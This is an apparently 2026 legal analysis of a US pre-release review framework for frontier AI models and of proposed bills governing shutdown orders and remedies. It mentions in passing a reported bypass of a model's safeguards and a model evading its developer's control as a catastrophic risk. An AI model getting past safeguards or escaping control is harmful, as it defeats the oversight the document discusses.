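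The 30-day period ends at the planned release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order does not limit how long a model can stay restricted to those partners. A developer could therefore wait months to sell to everyone else even if the review finished on time.

Section 3(c), which says the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, gives developers limited protection because officials keep whatever powers other laws give them. Ten days after the signing, for example, Commerce used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Section 5 contains the usual clause that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't sue officials for breaking section 3(c). A developer could still cite section 3(c) to show that the order gives officials no power to compel a review, and officials would then have to name a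 statute that does.

### A framework nobody outside has read

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies present agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

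Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who were briefed on the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is a closed one (the developer keeps the weights to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Limiting employees' access could be burdensome because the leading developers use their unreleased models for their own programming and research, so a slow review would also delay work on the next model.

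CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI has submitted its Astra model and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Neither the government nor a company has to publish the result of a review, or even say that one took place. It is unknown what standards a model has to meet, what officials can do if they dislike what they find, and whether they can stop the 30-day clock, as BIS can when it reviews an export licence.

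In November the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had carried out the June order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A developer that reached an understanding with Cairncross can't hold his successor to it. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has about $10 million a year and no permanent leader, now report informally to the White House, according to two former officials quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

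### Day 45 of a 30-day review

Suppose a developer hands over a model and plans to give it to partners on day 31, but on day 45 officials are still asking for more time. The developer has no final agency action to challenge. It can't easily sue over the delay either, because the Supreme Court's ruling in Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004) limits such claims to specific steps that the law requires, and no statute requires the government to finish a voluntary review. The developer also may not know whom to sue, because an injunction has to name the responsible officer and officials from several parts of the administration share the work.

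The government's simplest defence would be that the developer is free to release the model whenever it likes. A judge would then probably dismiss a request to declare the review optional, because the two sides would agree on the point. But the defence would still help the developer, because Commerce would find it awkward to punish the developer for a release soon after government lawyers had told a court that nothing prevented it. If Commerce sent an export letter anyway, the developer would have an order to challenge, though under the statute that leaves judges the least to review.

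The developer's best precedent may be *Sackett v. EPA* (2012). The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore a building plot it considered protected wetland. They faced penalties of up to $75,000 a day, and the agency argued they couldn't sue until it took them to court. The Supreme Court unanimously let them sue. Justice Scalia wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) was not designed to enable "the strong-arming of regulated parties into 'voluntary compliance'" without judicial review.

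Unlike the Sacketts, who received a formal order with penalties attached, the developer has only a request. It would need evidence of what officials said would happen if it refused. A message threatening an export letter would come close to such an order, but the government would then argue that the threat was part of export control, which Congress exempted from the APA.

### When a request is a threat

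The courts have dealt with this problem most often in free-speech cases. In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies.

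The publishers sued, and the state replied that the distributor had been free to ignore the notices. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, reasoning that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It treated the notices as a system of prior restraint with none of the required safeguards.

The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Courts consider the official's power over the recipient, the wording, whether the official mentioned bad consequences, and how the recipient understood the message. Officials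 can still criticise and persuade forcefully. In 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages, so a successful claim of this kind is more likely to produce an injunction than money.

There is some evidence of pressure on AI developers to cooperate. After the June order against Anthropic, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS reminded Congress that his agency had "tools" to limit models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that developers saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a source who said the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". But Kessler was answering a question at a hearing, and nobody has published a message telling a particular developer to cooperate or face an order. Altman has also said that working closely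 with government safety institutes will become more important as models improve, and a developer that wants its model tested isn't being coerced.

Both precedents also protect speech, and a court may not accept that releasing a model is speech. Officials worried about hacking aren't trying to suppress an opinion, as Vullo allegedly was, and regulators routinely warn companies that they will enforce the law. *Bantam Books* is closer to prerelease review, because the commission's notices worked like a licensing scheme. A developer would have its best case if officials pressed it to change, for instance, what a model says about politics rather than how well it finds software flaws.

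In both cases, someone other than the party that gave in brought the suit: the publishers sued over pressure on their distributor, and the gun group sued over pressure on insurers. If a developer gives in and delays a model, its customers lose access, so a customer might have to sue and prove that officials caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users blamed government pressure for the removal of their posts, and lost because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such material. An AI developer also has its own reasons for a cautious launch, and a customer could hardly show that government pressure was the cause without reading what officials and the developer wrote to each other.

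### The records lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses or takes too long. The requester doesn't have to show any harm beyond the refusal, so a FOIA suit avoids most of the obstacles a customer or developer would face. On August 7 Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate repairs to software flaws. The group sued on September 1 in the federal trial court in Washington and requested a preliminary injunction.

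Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls the reviews a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and argues that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The group wanted the records by September 30. It argued that each new model goes through the review under rules that nobody can examine in time, and that Congress was about to decide whether to renew the legal protections GOLD EAGLE relies on. Judges have ordered records released quickly for similar reasons before, including during a presidential impeachment.

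The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

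| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity secrecy law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying cleared trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the same secrecy law; confidential business information |

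The grounds for withholding the framework look open to challenge. The national security exemption covers only properly classified material. In August a White House official suggested that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government may have classified it since, or may consider parts of it secret. The exemption for deliberation and legal advice covers only documents that stay within or between agencies, and officials went through the framework with private companies on August 4. Judges defer heavily to officials on classification, but they can read the documents in private and order the release of any part that isn't exempt.

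The only record on legal authority in the government's list is a draft written nine days before the order was signed. That fits the theory that a voluntary programme needs no statute, but it is harder to reconcile with the 28 messages, which suggest that officials were clearing individual customers for access. The first message is five weeks older than the framework, so officials seem to have started clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing it.

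On November 6, Bot Mutiny reported that it had found no court ruling on these exemptions. A win would get Protect Democracy documents but would not give anyone access to a model. An excluded customer could use the documents in its own lawsuit. Protect Democracy also runs less financial risk than Legion did, because a FOIA requester can recover legal fees if the agency gives in before judgment.

### Companies outside the process

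Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, wrote in a sworn statement supporting the suit (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, 2026) that around 100 organisations reportedly get early access to covered models, and that Legion can't find out whether its competitors are among them, let alone apply for early access itself. He must decide whether to move engineers from product work to building backups in case of another shutdown, without knowing what would trigger one.

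A would-be trusted partner probably has the best claim of anyone outside the process. The APA's definition of a licence includes any "form of permission", and a message clearing one customer but not another could qualify. If it does, officials are licensing without published criteria or reasons. The government would answer that developers pick the partners and that nobody has a right to an unreleased product. To explain the secrecy, the government says the partners come from customer lists that developers submitted to the National Cyber Director, which gives some support to both sides.

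An excluded company should therefore ask the developer whether it was on the list, and then ask the Director in writing to clear the company. Section 555(e) of the APA requires an agency to give prompt notice, with brief reasons, when it denies a written request made in connection with one of its proceedings. A refusal would give the company something to challenge. The Director seems more likely not to reply, and the company would then need to persuade a court that the clearances are a proceeding.

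Smaller developers have a weaker claim, because they don't need the government's permission to release anything. Nolan reported that they worry customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A court would want evidence of lost sales, and officials need only a rational reason for testing the strongest models first. These developers could also argue that the companies invited on August 4 formed an advisory committee, which by law must have balanced membership and usually must meet in public. Judges have often rejected that argument when the people at a meeting gave only their individual views.

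Developers of open-weight models are exempt for now, but Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the review to those models. If officials pressed a developer not to post its weights, the developer could argue that they were stopping a publication. That dispute would be closer to *Bantam Books* than one over a delay to a hosted service.

### The September accord

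On September 29 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The six companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign. The accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

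According to Hindustan Times, the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could eventually become part of laws or regulations. Suppose the companies had also promised to have their outside auditors in place by December 31, and the government had promised minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by January 31.

If a company had no auditor on January 1, neither the government nor a customer could get a court to make it hire one. But the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, as it has with companies that ignored their own privacy policies, and investors can sue over false statements about compliance. A company that openly admits it is late has deceived nobody, so its main worry would be how officials treat its next model.

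If the government missed its own date for the standards, a claim for delay would fail for the same reason as one over a slow review, because no statute would require the standards. A company that had kept every promise still could not sue on the accord if Commerce shut down its model. It could use a favourable audit as evidence, particularly if officials claimed that the danger was too urgent for a hearing. An unfavourable audit, which the company would also have paid for, would help the government in the same way.

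## Remedies in new and proposed AI laws (2023 to December 2026)

A developer can't sue over a late voluntary review because no statute obliges officials to finish one. By December 2026 several members of Congress had drafted such a statute. Their drafts differ widely in what a developer could do after a refusal, and the developer's position depends heavily on whether it or the government has to go to court.

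### The first licensing proposals

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body, but their one-page outline included no deadline for decisions and no right of appeal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says federal officials now worry more about overregulation than they did in 2023.

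The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research group, published an ambitious early proposal, *Model Legislation* (2024). It combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, new liability rules, a dedicated office and emergency powers. The emergency powers drew criticism, including a claim in *Reason* magazine that they could last six months. Green-Lowe, the group's director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the President approved them.

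Automatic expiry helps a company that is afraid to sue, because the order ends without a lawsuit. Requiring the President to approve extensions is a weaker check, because the officials who request them work for the President.

In December 2024 a group of U.S. senators introduced a bill, S. 5616, that would have created an AI safety review office. It lapsed a few weeks later. The Center for AI Policy published a new model bill in 2025, which Congress did not pass either.

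### Four proposals in late 2026

The most detailed current proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. In November Trahan outlined a revision that would leave stronger state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 that no bill text had followed, so the July text remains the best guide to the remedies.

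In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a private draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, Commerce officials could not shut down a model themselves and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

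| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government, with a new regulator in Commerce | The government, by withholding approval |
| On what finding | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale | "Serious and immediate danger" | None needed before approval |
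| How fast | At once, for up to 45 days, then in 90-day periods | When the judge rules | — | From the start |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Commerce | Commerce | — | Probably the developer |
| Appeal | Commerce hearing, then the courts once there is a final order | Presumably an ordinary appeal | "Due process", without details | — |
| If officials are late | The first order lapses | The model stays available | — | The model stays off the market, unless the law sets a default |

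A dash means that the sponsors' announcement and early press accounts give no detail on that point. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have also been working on a power to block unsafe models.

None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. Pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

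### Forty-five days without a judge

The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without permission and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous one. The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination of danger and would take effect when the developer received it. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait.

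The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, which is a low standard. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief.

The bill helps developers most through its time limits, and chip exporters waiting on BIS have no comparable protection. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, and the Secretary can't issue a final order until he has ruled on any hearing the developer asked for. If he never rules, the developer gets its model back on day 45. The Secretary can issue a new provisional order only on materially different facts. A developer that asks for a hearing on day 1 should have a decision by day 31, and the provisional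 order lapses a week after the decision unless a final order has replaced it.

The provisions on court review are much less generous. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If he lifted the provisional order before then, it seems no court could ever review it. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so an identical order under this bill could begin and end without any court review.

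The bill preserves claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. It's less clear that a developer could use this exception to argue that a particular order punished it for criticising officials, the kind of claim Anthropic won in California. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether, so the developer would have a decent argument.

A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a fresh finding. The developer could sue in the federal trial court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. But the judge could suspend the order only after finding it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so showing a promising case and irreparable harm wouldn't be enough. The developer also couldn't defy the order and challenge it later, because the bill bars courts from re-examining a final order in an enforcement case. Fines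 would reach $10 million a day.

Only the developer can ask for a hearing, although the order also binds anyone who knowingly acts with the developer to break it, which could include a cloud company. Customers could presumably sue once there was a final order, but they would have to show standing.

### Would it have stopped the June letter?

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the section as "the exclusive means". The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model on that ground, and a developer could sue over an action that bypassed the procedure. A broad reading might also cover a request backed by a threat, which is hard for a developer to challenge now.

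The FRONTIER Act would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, Homeland Security probably couldn't use its power against an imminent catastrophic risk, because the FRONTIER Act recognises later or separate powers only if they expressly mention its emergency section.

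The June letter might still have survived a challenge under the bill. Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models, and Commerce could argue that this is a different ground from catastrophic risk. Anthropic would cite David Sacks's "cyber weapon" remark as evidence that catastrophic risk was the real reason. The bill applies if catastrophic risk was a "substantial" part of the ground for an action, so the case would depend on officials' actual reasons.

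Anthropic's main defence in June, that other public models could do the same things, might not work under this bill. Help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available", but the exclusion for public information covers only sources "other than a foundation model". Commerce would say that a rival's chatbot therefore doesn't count.

### Which side has to go to court

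Under Anthropic's draft, a model stays available until Commerce persuades a judge to stop it, whereas an approval system requires the developer to get the regulator's agreement before release and to sue if it wants to challenge a refusal.

Anthropic's California case gives a realistic idea of how long a developer with a finished model might wait for a court to reject a regulator's objection to it. Judge Lin issued a preliminary ruling 17 days after the company sued and a final one after 171 days, which is quick for a case of that size.

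Under an approval law with a 90-day deadline, a regulator could refuse on day 90 and the developer could sue on day 100. At Lin's pace, the developer would win on day 271. If the judge cancelled the refusal and sent the application back, and the regulator took another 90 days to approve it, the model would go on sale on day 361. A preliminary injunction probably wouldn't help much, because it normally preserves the existing position, and the model would never have had a licence.

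Suppose the government needs a court order to stop a release. The developer launches on day 0, Commerce goes to the judge the same day, and the judge grants an emergency order on day 1. Under the ordinary federal rules, the order lasts up to 14 days and the judge can extend it once for the same period. On day 17 the judge hears both sides, finds the evidence weak and lets the order end. The developer has lost 16 days of sales instead of almost a year.

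The comparison changes considerably if the regulator was right about the danger. If the law requires approval before release, nobody outside the company gets the model, and the lawsuit fails on day 271. If the regulator must instead go to court to stop a release, the public has the model for a day, or for much longer if the danger takes time to emerge. Amazon's researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards three days after its release. A short exposure may be tolerable for a hosted model, but if the developer has posted the weights, thousands of people can copy them within a day, and a court cannot recover the copies.

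US merger law has a compromise that would suit AI models fairly well. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, a period officials can extend by asking for more information. If officials want to block the deal, they generally have to go to court. A law on AI models could require 30 days' notice before release, so that a judge could act while the model was still private. Accounts of Anthropic's draft describe no such waiting period. The voluntary framework already provides for a 30-day review, but officials don't have to sue at the end of it.

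The burden of proof matters most when the tests are ambiguous, as they often will be for frontier models. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective, so the FDA can refuse approval without proving harm. To block a merger, the government has to prove its case against the deal. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the drug stays off the market and the merger goes ahead.

Anthropic's draft would place a heavy burden on the government. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told his followers that the proposal was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The incidents that leading labs have disclosed have not so far caused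 more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Anthropic had an interest in making officials persuade a judge first, since the Commerce Department had shut down two of its models four months earlier. The idea is still respectable and resembles what the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman*. Judges may well grant most such requests at first, as Judge Warren did when the government sought to block the hydrogen bomb article.

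### When the regulator is late

A law that requires approval needs to say what happens if the regulator never decides. The most attractive option for developers is deemed approval, which treats an application as approved if the regulator misses its deadline. The United States has used it for phone masts and drugs.

Since 2012 federal law has required cities to approve minor changes to existing phone masts. The FCC gave cities 60 days to act. If a city misses that deadline, the application counts as granted once the company notifies the city, and a city that disagrees has to sue. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015. The FCC did not make approval automatic for new masts. If a city misses the deadline for a new mast, courts presume that it acted unreasonably, but the company still has to go to court for its permit.

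The distinction is sensible. Congress had already decided that minor changes deserved approval, so approving them automatically would rarely be a mistake, but nobody has decided that a new frontier model deserves approval.

Drug trials are a closer comparison because people can get hurt. A company that wants to test a new drug on humans may begin 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The agency must give its reasons for a hold, such as an unreasonable risk to the volunteers, and must reply within 30 days after the company answers all its objections. Letting trials begin when the agency doesn't respond is fairly safe because officials can easily impose a hold, and because early trials usually involve few people under close medical supervision.

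The United States once had a similar rule for selling drugs. Under a 1938 law, a new drug application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. She still had not cleared the drug when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended the rule and required the FDA to approve each new drug before sale.

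Frances Kelsey of the FDA was right to hold up thalidomide by repeatedly requesting more data, but any official facing a deemed approval rule for models could use the same method. BIS already restarts its 90-day clock by returning applications as deficient. The deadline might therefore bring developers more questions instead of faster decisions.

Deadlines may also affect the quality of decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers published corrected figures but stood by their conclusion. The same year, Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews had saved patients at least 140,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to unsafe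 drugs.

Both findings could be true. Faster approval was very valuable because sick people were waiting for the drugs, and a bad drug usually harmed only those who took it. A model's benefits are harder to measure, and a bad model could hurt people who never used it. The drug studies also concern deadlines that officials rush to meet, but a drug isn't automatically approved if the FDA misses one, so the studies probably understate the risk of automatic approval.

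The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a release gate is only as effective as the capacity of the Commerce Department's testing centre allows. If the centre were understaffed, a rule treating its silence as approval would let models through unchecked, while a rule treating silence as refusal would block the whole industry. The institute counts only about five frontier labs, so the centre would need far fewer reviewers than the FDA and could hardly blame delays on a queue like the one that defeated Barr Laboratories' claim against the FDA.

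Congress could also limit what a developer may do when the regulator doesn't answer its request. For instance, after 30 days without an answer, the developer might be allowed to offer a hosted model to a few hundred vetted customers but still need approval for a general release. Drug trials work in a similar way. Such a rule would do little for a company that wanted to publish its model's weights, because anyone can copy published weights and so their release can't be staged.

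### Evidence the developer can't see

The FRONTIER Act would entitle a developer to "all information on which the Secretary relied", and its hearing clause makes no exception for classified evidence. Officials would surely resist handing over intelligence about foreign hackers. They might also withhold test results, since the government already uses a classified process to decide which models its voluntary reviews cover.

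The usual compromise is to show the classified evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. Lawyers for detainees at Guantánamo Bay have worked this way for years. In a case about an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, the Ninth Circuit held that officials should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a cleared lawyer see the file. But the court found the mistake harmless and gave the charity no remedy for it.

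Lawyers with security clearances can't tell their clients what classified evidence they have read. Britain is stricter, and normally bars its special advocates, who see secret evidence on behalf of an excluded party, from discussing the case with that party after seeing it. The US government also decides who gets a clearance, and the Supreme Court has left courts very little power to review those decisions. Getting a clearance can take months, while the FRONTIER Act's hearing would be over in 40 days.

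An engineer with a security clearance would often be more useful than a lawyer with one. The Defense Department's case against Anthropic rested on a mistaken belief that the company could alter Claude during a military operation, and spotting an error like that takes technical knowledge. The largest developers already employ people with clearances because those companies work for the military. Congress could help smaller developers by having the court keep a list of lawyers and technical experts with clearances who are ready to start on the day of an order.

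### Paying for a mistaken shutdown

The FRONTIER Act's emergency section doesn't provide compensation, and accounts of Anthropic's draft mention none. Making the government go to court first wouldn't solve this, because federal court rules exempt the US government from posting the bond that a private company normally has to post when it wins a preliminary injunction. That bond can compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong.

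Congress has been much kinder to builders. On December 1 the House voted 249 to 176 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). The Senate had already passed it, and Trump has signalled that he will sign it. National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* describes what it offers the owner of a project that has all its federal permits:

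- An agency can't revoke a permit or interfere with the project unless it proves that one of six exceptions applies.
- If the agency fails, the owner gets the permit back, along with legal fees and the costs of delay.
- If the agency acted in bad faith, the owner also gets 25% to 50% of what it had spent on development and construction.

Applicants can also sue over missed deadlines, and the court keeps the case to make sure the agency complies. The phone customers in *TRAC* won roughly the same supervision, but Congress has now written it into the statute. For certain energy projects, an applicant can recover at least half the expected construction cost if a permit is more than 60 days late as part of a pattern of unequal treatment.

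In a letter to senators, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), environmental law scholars called these payments "a taxpayer-funded windfall for developers" and the protected permits "forever permits". They also expect the bill to protect gas-powered data centres. If so, the remedies for a data centre could be far better than those for the models running inside it. However, one of the exceptions covers any action under an "applicable law or regulation", which an agency might interpret very broadly.

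The bad-faith formula would be a poor fit for AI. A developer that had spent $1 billion on a model could collect at least $250 million for the hypothetical 18-day shutdown, which cost it $50 million. An official facing that bill might leave a dangerous model running. The rules on delay costs and legal fees would work fairly well for AI, because they are based on the actual loss. Putting the burden of proof on the agency would help even a developer that wasn't seeking money.

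### State rights to compute, and treaties

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to enact a Right to Compute Act, which protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. Any government restriction on that ability must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, which is close to the strictest test in American constitutional law.

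If a Montana agency ordered a data centre to stop hosting a model, the owner could argue that a narrower order would have been enough, such as one blocking particular uses. The Act lists some interests that count as compelling, including risk management where AI controls critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't help against the kinds of order that companies faced in 2026, because a state law can't bind the Commerce Department or override a federal licence. Montana's legislature can also repeal it or add exceptions at any time. Opinion elsewhere may be moving the other way, since voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, by Crowell & Moring's count.

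A treaty could impose a far stricter limit than any of the American bills. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 100 times that amount. Under the draft, disputes are between governments, which can raise concerns about each other's conduct. This is normal for arms control, but a company whose training run is stopped by mistake would have to seek help from its own government or courts.

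American courts would probably accept a treaty cap as a good reason for refusing permission, so the company's remedies would depend on the statute implementing the treaty. A useful precedent is the 1998 statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let companies sue the United States if international inspectors took their property or caused them certain other kinds of harm.
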